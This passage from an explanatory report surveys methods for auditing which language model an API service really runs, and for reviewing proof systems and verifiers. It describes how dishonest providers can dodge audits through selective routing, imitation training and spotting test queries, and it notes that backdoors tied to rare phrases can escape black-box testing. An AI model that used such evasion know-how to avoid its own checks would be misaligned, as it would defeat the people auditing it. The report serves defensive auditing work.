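For each of the six counts, she squares its distance from the average count for that reply and divides by that average. The total is 2·(10²/50 + 2.5²/32.5 + 7.5²/17.5), or 10.8. With three possible replies, two identical sources give a total this large only about 0.45% of the time. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is 5.99, so she would flag this service.

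Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use this statistic to audit relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. They ask five questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, 50 times each and combine the five results. For four advertised models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, they simulated a relay answering with each of 16 models in turn. The test was right more than 99.5% of the time, at a cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit. The auditor also needs 5,000 replies from the official service, which cost at most 96 cents and can be reused.

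Counting identical replies doesn't work when replies are long, because hardly any two are the same. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead counts the positions at which two replies have the same word or piece of a word. If both sources run the same model, replies from different sources should be about as similar as replies from the same source.

Suppose the trusted copy writes "Yes you can" and "Yes you may", while the service writes "Yes one can" and "Yes one may". Replies from the same source match at two word positions, and replies from different sources match at 1.5 on average, so the distance is 2 + 2 − 2·1.5 = 1. To judge whether that is large, the auditor splits the four replies into two pairs in every possible way and recomputes the distance. Two of the three splits give 1, so four replies are far too few to show that the sources differ.

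### The 2024 audit of Llama services

Gao and colleagues' test used about ten replies to each of 25 prompts. In a median of 77.4% of trials, it detected that a provider had compressed a model or added a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in the model's text. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It always detected a switch to an unrelated model, but detected switches within the Llama family only about 75% of the time.

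"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests, run in summer 2024, of 31 commercial endpoints where nine companies each offered one or more of four Llama models. An endpoint passed if its replies were consistent with either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version of Meta's released weights. Eleven endpoints failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Some of the eleven were as far from Meta's weights as a different company's model would be, but this doesn't show that they ran another company's model. One flagged service gave unusually uniform replies. Its three published answers to one prompt all named the same publisher and year, which a less random sampling setting could also produce. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. According to the paper, none of the companies saw the results before publication.

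More recent results for resellers are worse. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 11 of 24 endpoints failed an identity check. One endpoint advertised as GPT-5 appeared to be running GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

### One-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ from model to model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47, Llama 3.3 mostly returned 53, and Qwen3-Max returned 42 all 30 times.

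Bruckner put ten such questions to 165 models in four languages, for a total of $34. An auditor who uses all 40 combinations of question and language sends about 600 queries. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, she wrongly rejects 7.3% of honest services and wrongly accepts 7.3% of substitutes. With eight combinations, or about 120 queries, both rates are 10.6%.

The answers also revealed a model that one company marketed as its own but that Bruckner couldn't tell apart from an open Qwen model.

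### Services that divert some of their requests

Suppose the service in the colour example was running a substitute and now uses it for only 10% of requests. Blue then makes up 58% of its replies, green 30.5% and red 11.5%. To reach the same total of 10.8, the customer would need about 7,600 replies from each source instead of 100.

She needs far fewer requests if the substitute often gives a reply that the advertised model never gives. Suppose the substitute says "teal" 80% of the time. With 10% of requests diverted, each reply has an 8% chance of exposing the provider, and 36 requests expose it 95% of the time. With 5% diverted, she needs 74 requests for the same chance. Halving the diverted share therefore roughly doubles the number of requests she needs, whereas it roughly quadruples the number needed to compare frequencies.

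*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces IRIS, a test based on this effect. The auditor asks the advertised model and a library of likely substitutes for random numbers or strings, and trains a classifier to recognise replies that are atypical of the advertised model. The auditor then queries the service and counts the atypical replies. For the median pair of models, about 64 queries were enough to tell a service that diverted 5% of requests from an honest one, with 95% of rankings correct. Diversion rates of 10%, 20% and 40% required about 32, 16 and 8 queries.

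IRIS also estimates the share of requests diverted to a substitute model. Suppose 2% of the advertised model's replies and 80% of the substitute's are atypical. If 20 of 80 replies from the service are atypical, the estimate is (0.25 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or 29%.

In tests on 17 commercial models, IRIS used 80 queries and detected a diversion of 30% in 85% of cases, with false alarms in 1.7%. These figures cover 218 of the 272 pairs of models. In the other 54, the models were too similar or the advertised model had no distinctive patterns in its replies. The replies came from real models, but the researchers simulated the diversion.

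The auditor has to fix the number of queries in advance. *SLICE* (2026) removes this requirement by using two of the IRIS prompts to produce a range for the diverted share that stays valid as replies come in, so the auditor can stop whenever the range is narrow enough.

*API-TAIL* works with ordinary prompts and doesn't need a library of substitutes. But the auditor has to run the advertised model herself, which restricts the test to open models. For each reply from the service, she uses her copy to calculate how improbable its words are. Suppose that at each of 20 places in a reply, the model gives the usual word a probability of 90% and a rarer one 10%. Its replies will contain two rarer words on average, with a standard deviation of 1.34. A reply with seven is 3.7 standard deviations above the average, and the test counts any reply more than 3 standard deviations above as atypical.

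Before counting atypical replies, the auditor finds the randomness setting at which the replies as a whole look most typical, because an honest provider may use a different setting from hers. She then compares the count with the counts from her own copy of the model under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations. For long replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was five atypical replies in 200.

With 10% of 200 requests diverted, the test caught the provider at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But when replies were long, it almost never detected one version of the previous Qwen release, catching it only 7% of the time even with 25% of 400 requests diverted. In nearly all audits, the test also passed the services that openly ran 4-bit copies of the Qwen model, so it would probably miss secret compression too.

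The results below are for different tasks, so they don't rank the tests.

| Test | Requests per audit | What the auditor needs besides the service's text | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | Replies from a trusted copy | Median of 77% for compression and watermarks |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | Replies from a trusted endpoint | Over 99.5% correct verdicts on complete swaps, for four advertised models |
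| Bruckner | About 120 | Replies from a trusted endpoint | 10.6% errors of each kind |
| IRIS | 80 | Replies from a trusted endpoint and from likely substitutes | 85% detection at 30% diversion, excluding hard pairs |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 | The model's weights and a graphics chip | At least 69% detection at 10% diversion in 13 of 16 settings |

### Honest services that look dishonest

All these tests detect a difference but don't identify its cause. Miao and colleagues point out that a reseller can fail their test while running the promised model if it adds a hidden prompt, a search tool or a text filter. Changing only the serving program can also alter a model's output, according to *API-TAIL*, which cites controlled experiments in *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026). IRIS could tell apart providers of the same open model in 14 of 15 pairs, which the researchers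 attribute to compression and differences in low-level software.

Bruckner found smaller effects. The median distance between two providers' versions of the same model was 0.227, compared with 0.140 between two halves of one model's replies and 0.463 between different models. Ten of 34 pairs of providers exceeded a cutoff set at the 5th percentile of distances between different models. Bruckner describes these pairs as differing more than two distinct models typically do, but this overstates the result, because 95% of pairs of different models are further apart than the cutoff.

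Wang and colleagues measured how much a hidden prompt alone can distort a test. They kept the weights of five small models fixed and tried three system prompts on each. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, sometimes when the added prompt was a single space. RUT, which also uses token probabilities from the trusted copy, was wrong in 8. Such prompts may be common, since a scan of 75 real endpoints found that 44% departed from the model's official chat template.

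To avoid this problem, their own test, AgentProv, looks at the model's actions instead of its words. It offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three email services, and records which one the model picks. The test was wrong in only 1 of the 15 cases, and with 1,000 queries it distinguished all 630 pairs of models. But it sometimes missed a provider that sent half or more of its requests to a cheaper model.

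A test that is insensitive to hidden prompts helps a customer check which weights are running, but she can't use it to check whether a hidden prompt tells the model to favour the provider's products.

The auditor can reduce false alarms by allowing for more kinds of honest behaviour, as *API-TAIL* does. On 26 honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. Before the researchers allowed for settings that discourage repetition, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in up to 27% of audits. However, a wider allowance makes real model substitutions harder to detect.

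Even a low error rate can produce mostly false accusations when cheating is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 services cheat and an auditor checks them all with Bruckner's 120 questions. She would flag about 45 cheating services and 101 honest ones. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats the false-alarm rate as its main safety metric because accusing an honest provider is harmful. A flagged service should get a chance to explain its configuration.

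A difference between a hosted model and its reference may also be harmless. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models with a trusted reference. The size of a version's deviation had little detectable relation to its score on a science exam. But versions with occasional large deviations did worse on long software tasks, which give such deviations more chances to occur.

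### Providers that recognise the test

A dishonest provider can look for signs of an audit and send any request it suspects to the advertised model. Fang and colleagues note that the provider may choose which model to use based on the question, the account or the time. In the "teal" example, suppose the provider diverts 10% of ordinary requests to the substitute but recognises nine in ten of the auditor's. Only about 1% of her requests then reach the substitute, and her chance of exposing the provider with 36 requests falls from 95% to 25%.

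A provider can easily recognise test questions from a published list. Wu and colleagues argue that keeping the list secret only delays this, because the questions may leak or the provider may work them out from repeated audits. Adding a fresh random number to each question stops the provider from preparing answers in advance, but the provider can still recognise the type of question.

Bruckner argues that there are endless ways to ask for a random colour or city, and that a provider able to imitate the right answers to all of them would save little over running the real model. But he leaves for future work a test of whether rewording the request preserves a model's answers. A provider might also notice a new account that asks for 120 random words.

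A provider can instead train the substitute to imitate the advertised model. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to copy a larger one's tool choices in 48 situations. The small model passed the audit on those situations but failed on 12 new ones. Instructing a cheaper model to imitate the advertised one didn't work at all. Zhang and colleagues cite other work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to pass fingerprint audits.

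Fresh, private questions therefore help against imitation, and questions that look like ordinary use help against selective routing. An auditor could avoid sending test questions by scoring replies that customers have already received. *API-TAIL* seems suited to this because it needs only one reply to each ordinary prompt, though the researchers tested it on prompts they sent themselves. The audit by Godinot and colleagues hides which answers the auditor reads, but the provider has to agree to take part.

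### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. A model has so many possible inputs that, without further assumptions, testing some of them can't guarantee how it behaves on the rest. If a backdoor responds only to one rare phrase, test questions will almost certainly miss it. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which inputs are likely to cause failures, examine the model's internal values, or retrain it briefly to see whether a harmful ability resurfaces. To limit leaks, the paper suggests giving auditors a restricted interface or having them work on site, as nuclear inspectors do.

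*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works for any kind of model, and according to the paper it guarantees that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Selective routing undermines that guarantee, because the auditor's queries may go to a different system from the one customers use.

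Casper and colleagues are right that certification requires more than public access, because a regulator that certifies a model's safety needs to look for failures that ordinary questions won't reveal. However, an auditor with access to the weights still needs a proof, an attestation or a test of the public service to check that the service runs them.

Black-box tests are the only option here that doesn't require the provider's consent, although its terms of service may restrict automated queries. They work best for detecting a reseller that swaps models on a large scale, because the auditor can use the original company's service or an open model's weights as a reference. They are of little use for detecting a provider that alters one customer's answer.

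These tests are also weaker when the suspect is the model's developer, since nobody else has a trusted copy. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing a service with its own earlier replies, which can reveal a change but can't show that the original model was the promised one. A loan applicant can check even less, because she has only one decision and nothing to compare it with. A regulator that had recorded the certified model's decisions on invented applications could later resubmit the applications from ordinary-looking accounts. A different decision would show that something had changed, but matching decisions wouldn't rule out changes for other applicants, as Verma and colleagues calculated for fairness audits.

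## Faults in proof systems and verifiers, and how to look for them

A cryptographic proof can give a regulator much stronger evidence than a comparison of replies, but only if the proof system rejects false statements. Kim (2026), in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, separates three requirements: the protocol must catch false claims about the circuit, the circuit must express exactly the intended statement, and the commitment must tie the prover to one set of data. Anyone a lender asks to rely on its proofs can review each requirement.

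### Start with the statement

A verifier program checks one exact statement, which may be narrower than the claim in the announcement. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that proofs of inference can show that a committed model produced each response, but FlashProve's default proof covers only one token.

The reviewer should list every input to the verifier program, such as the model's commitment, the application and the decision, and find out who supplies each one. She can then change one input at a time and rerun the program with the same proof. If the verifier accepts a proof of "refuse" after she changes the decision to "approve", the proof does not show which decision the model made.

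### Missing constraints

A circuit is a list of equations that the prover's values must satisfy. If one is missing, the prover can choose false values that satisfy the others, and the proof passes. More randomness in the protocol does not help, because, as Kim puts it, the protocol then proves a weaker statement than intended "with probability one".

Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues studied 141 vulnerabilities in real proof systems of this kind in *SoK: What Don't We Know?* (2024). Nearly all the faults they found in circuits were missing constraints. Ordinary use doesn't reveal these faults, because an honest prover's values satisfy the missing constraints anyway.

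In the earlier division of 55 by 16, the correct quotient is 3 and the remainder is 7. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 101 and the circuit limits the remainder to between 0 and 15 but puts no limit on the quotient. The circuit then also accepts a quotient of 85 with a remainder of 8, because 85·16 + 8 = 1,368, which is 55 modulo 101. Each of the 16 possible remainders has a quotient that the circuit accepts, so a dishonest lender could choose among 16 results for this step.

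A reviewer can find this fault by counting solutions. In a small field, a program can try every quotient and remainder for each input and check that the circuit accepts exactly one pair. Testing only a few inputs can miss the fault. For example, if the circuit limits the quotient to between 0 and 6, dividing 55 has only one answer, but dividing 5 has two: 0 with remainder 5, and 6 with remainder 10. Lowering the limit to 5 removes the second answer, but then an honest prover can't divide the numbers 96 to 100. Solberg proves for Sable that every component of the circuit has exactly one satisfying output.

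For a whole network, the reviewer can modify the prover so that it changes one intermediate value and then builds a complete proof using that value. Changing a byte in a finished proof is a much weaker test, because the hashes no longer match and the verifier rejects the proof before checking the equations.

### The Orchard flaw

A fault of this kind went unnoticed for four years in Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private payments. Payments in its Orchard pool carry zero-knowledge proofs that they create no new money. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby report in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that the circuit left one element under-constrained from its launch in May 2022 until an emergency fix at the start of June 2026. A prover could put false inputs into a multiplication on an elliptic curve, and the check would still pass.

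OSV's *CVE-2026-54496* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, attributes the flaw to a missing copy constraint and rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. A copy constraint forces two cells of the circuit to hold the same value. In a neural network, one cell might hold a neuron's total as the output of the matrix product, and another might hold it as the input to ReLU. Without a constraint linking them, a lender could correctly prove that the total is 5 and that ReLU turns 0 into 0, even though ReLU should have received 5.

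Taylor Hornby found the flaw on 29 May 2026, the day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, while using that model for a targeted review of the circuit. With the model's help, Hornby also wrote a complete exploit, which created unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network. The developers say the flaw went unnoticed through years of scrutiny by many of the world's best cryptographers. A reviewer therefore shouldn't treat an old audit as sufficient, and should ask for a new review whenever much stronger tools appear. The security firm zkSecurity began another audit of the circuit on 8 June, with two consultants working for one week.

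The developers think that nobody exploited the flaw before the fix, but nobody can confirm this from the proofs, which hide the payments. A lender whose proof system had such a flaw would have a similar problem, since its false proofs would look like its true ones. But if it had kept its weights and the applications, a regulator could make it prove the old decisions again with the corrected system. The reviewer should therefore ask how long the lender keeps both.

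### Counts and values at full size

A false relation can pass if values wrap around the field or if there are too many lookups. A demonstration on a short text may be too small to cause either problem.

Solberg calculates that the sum of weights in Sable's softmax can reach 2³⁰ over 2²⁰ tokens. The prime is about 2³¹, so a text twice as long could exceed it. A Sable proof that didn't split its lookups into chunks would exceed LogUp's limit on the number of lookups much sooner, after roughly 80 tokens. This assumes about 26 million lookups per token, the rate for a 4,096-token text.

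The reviewer can do this calculation herself from the longest text the service accepts, the number of lookups that text produces and the largest value each sum can reach. She should then check that the verifier program rejects anything longer, because a dishonest prover can bypass a limit that only its own software enforces.

### Where the random challenges come from

To test whether the Fiat–Shamir hash covers the whole statement and every earlier message, the reviewer changes each of them in turn and checks that the next challenge changes. She should also check how many values a challenge can take. Sable computes modulo a 31-bit prime. If each challenge were a single 31-bit number, a sum-check with 40 rounds and degree-3 polynomials would have a soundness error of 120 divided by the prime, or about 1 in 18 million, and a prover could retry until it succeeded. Sable builds each of these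 challenges from four 31-bit numbers, which lowers the error to about 2⁻¹¹⁷.

A correctly implemented proof system can still accept a false statement if the circuit can compute the Fiat-Shamir hash. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that this is a practical problem for GKR-style proofs. For any hash function, they could build a circuit for which a prover can produce an accepted proof of a false statement. They could also rewrite any circuit so that it computed the same function but allowed an accepted proof of a false output they had chosen.

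Running the circuit on test inputs therefore can't show that it is safe. Somebody has to read the circuit itself, and the lender shouldn't be free to write it. Proposed fixes include using a hash that takes more sequential steps than the circuit has layers, so that the circuit can't compute it, and restricting which circuits the verifier accepts. A standard network whose circuit follows from a published architecture leaves a lender little room to plant anything. A second proof that checks the first needs more care, because its circuit has to compute the hash to do the check.

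### Security levels that rest on a conjecture

Developers usually state security in bits. A level of 100 bits means a forger should expect to need about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. This figure may depend on assumptions that developers don't state alongside it.

Of the 103 bits in Sable's error of 2⁻¹⁰³, about 73 come from the 153 places the verifier opens and 30 from a proof of work. Before the prover learns which places those are, it has to find an input whose hash starts with 30 zero bits, which takes about a billion tries. Counting these 30 bits is legitimate because a forger has to repeat this work for every new attempt, but the reviewer should check that the verifier program tests for the proof of work.

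The number of places to open depends on how the error-correcting code behaves under folding. If a cheating prover's table is wrong in 40% of places, one opening finds an error 40% of the time. But the prover folds the table repeatedly, so designers must prove that this doesn't make the errors disappear. For a code that doubles the length of the data, as Sable's does, theorems guarantee that the errors survive up to an error share of about 29%. For years, many designers assumed this was true up to almost 50%.

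| Basis | Error share that folding preserves | Chance that one opening misses | Openings for 73 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | 29% | 71% | 146 |
| Conjecture | Nearly 50% | Just over 50% | About 73 |

Developers could therefore advertise 103 bits of security for a system that opened 73 places and added 30 bits of proof of work, but the theorems would guarantee only about 66. Bitcoin's miners together compute more than 2⁶⁶ hashes every second. But the best known attacks are far slower than the theorems allow for, so a forger who could do that much work wouldn't necessarily break the system.

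Systems such as Plonky2 and early versions of SP1, which developers use for general computations, relied on the conjecture. In late 2025, Crites and Stewart disproved its strongest form in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* and proposed a slightly weaker one. Solberg uses only proven bounds for Sable. In one step of FlashProve-Next, Song allows for the possibility that up to 30% of the columns of the committed weights can fall outside the part that the setup proof guarantees. Adding the share of places where two different codewords can agree gives a 55% chance that one opening misses a false claim, so all 123 openings miss it with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁶. Theorems cover a share of 30% for such a code.

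Smaller losses also add up. A lookup may combine several numbers into one using powers of a single random number. Solberg shows that this loses 3 bits for a group of eight numbers, and Sable avoids the loss by drawing a separate random number for each position. The reviewer should ask for a complete list of these losses, with a theorem or conjecture supporting each.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

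Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, with a small core program, the kernel, that checks every step. Anthropic and its collaborators used it to prove that FlashProve's protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++. According to Help Net Security, a Lean proof shows that the slow verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The evidence for the fast verifier is that it agreed with the slow one on every test proof.

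That is weak evidence against forgery, because a forger would look for a proof on which the two verifiers disagree. A regulator can remove most of this risk by running the slow verifier on any important proof, such as one that will be used in court.

Anthropic says it doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so somebody has to read the Lean statements by hand. It also didn't formally verify the prover. A faulty prover could leak the lender's weights, but it can't make an honest verifier accept a false answer, because the soundness theorem holds however the prover behaves.

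*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) makes a similar point about proofs of new attacks. A Lean proof depends heavily on how the theorem is formulated, and checking the formulation often takes a human expert. Kim gives the example of a constraint in the circuit that links each level of a hash tree to the next. A theorem about honestly encoded data would hold even if this constraint were missing, because honest data satisfies it anyway. To catch this fault, the theorem has to cover any data a dishonest prover might send.

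The reviewer should also ask what the machine-checked proof covers. According to Kim, the Lean proof for Longfellow, another GKR-based system, assumes its circuit is correct, while the library for a system called GordieHowe also proves that each compiled circuit enforces its checks. Kim's own error bounds apply to the interactive protocol, not to the version where a hash supplies the challenges.

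A proof may also rest on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The Ethereum Foundation counted four explicit axioms in the Lean proofs for SP1. One false axiom would make it possible to prove anything. Lean can print the axioms a theorem depends on, and an unproven conjecture about error-correcting codes should appear in that list or among the theorem's assumptions.

The checker can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof that Lean displayed as checked. The bug affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. The reviewer should therefore find out which version checked the proof, then recheck the proof with a corrected version and, if possible, with an independent checker.

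Some tools help connect formal proofs to running code. The Lean library *ArkLib* contains definitions and proofs for sum-check, polynomial commitments and Fiat–Shamir, among other things. Many provers are written in Rust, and Aeneas and Hax translate Rust code into Lean, where developers can compare it with ArkLib's definitions.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

All of these checks assume that the underlying hashes, signatures and elliptic curves are secure. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company had found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies reported them to the US government and say they pose no immediate threat to the public.

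Neither company has named the affected cryptography or published its methods. They say only that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

The best public clue comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), which on 2 December told operators of sensitive US systems to speed up their move to those standards. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, by the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), points out that the list of algorithms operators should look for includes pairing-based cryptography, the EdDSA signature scheme and every elliptic curve except two large ones, but not RSA, the main older alternative. Valsorda infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare,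 who had received a briefing, went further and told people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, according to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (thezvi).

Hash functions are probably not among the affected algorithms. The companies say that NIST's post-quantum signature standards are unaffected, and one of these, SLH-DSA, relies only on hashing. But Merkle trees need a hash for which collisions are hard to find, and SLH-DSA doesn't, so the companies' statement doesn't rule out a problem for Merkle trees.

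Earlier findings by AI models concern public targets. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither affected systems in use. On 30 November, Anthropic also released papers on the lattice problems behind two of the post-quantum standards, but the main method is faster than older ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

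The run-up also showed that a commitment can fail without any mathematical advance. On 29 November, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted an unsalted hash of the title of one of the unreleased papers. By the next morning somebody had recovered the title, presumably by hashing guesses. A secret salt would have prevented this.

### What a break would undo

The damage would depend on which part failed.

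| Part of the check | What it relies on | What someone who broke it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model's identity | A hash without findable collisions | Get one model certified and serve another with the same root |
| Regulator's certificate | Signatures | Sign an uncertified model in the regulator's name |
| Signed decisions, as in OATH | Signatures | Frame an honest lender with a forged decision |
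| Hardware attestation | The chip maker's signatures | Imitate a protected chip |
| Proofs from Sable and FlashProve | Hashes | Prove false answers |
| Proofs from zkLLM and ZKML | Elliptic curves | Prove false answers |

A lender could cheat on its own certificate with just a hash collision, since it could prepare both models in advance. Finding a model that matches one someone else has already certified is much harder. If the elliptic curve used by KZG were broken, anyone could compute the secret number from the setup. None of these attacks would work against a live SafetyNets exchange, because it relies only on the client's random numbers.

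If Valsorda is right, the signatures are the most urgent problem for model certification. Sigstore, which the model-signing project recommends, uses P-256 by default. Valsorda recommends ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard, or larger curves and RSA keys as a stopgap.

When the regulator issues a new certificate, it also has to get customers' software to reject the old key, because a forger can use that key as long as the software accepts it. Signatures made with the old key then need separate evidence of their date. A certificate that many parties copied before the weakness became known is still good evidence, but one that a lender first produces afterwards is not.
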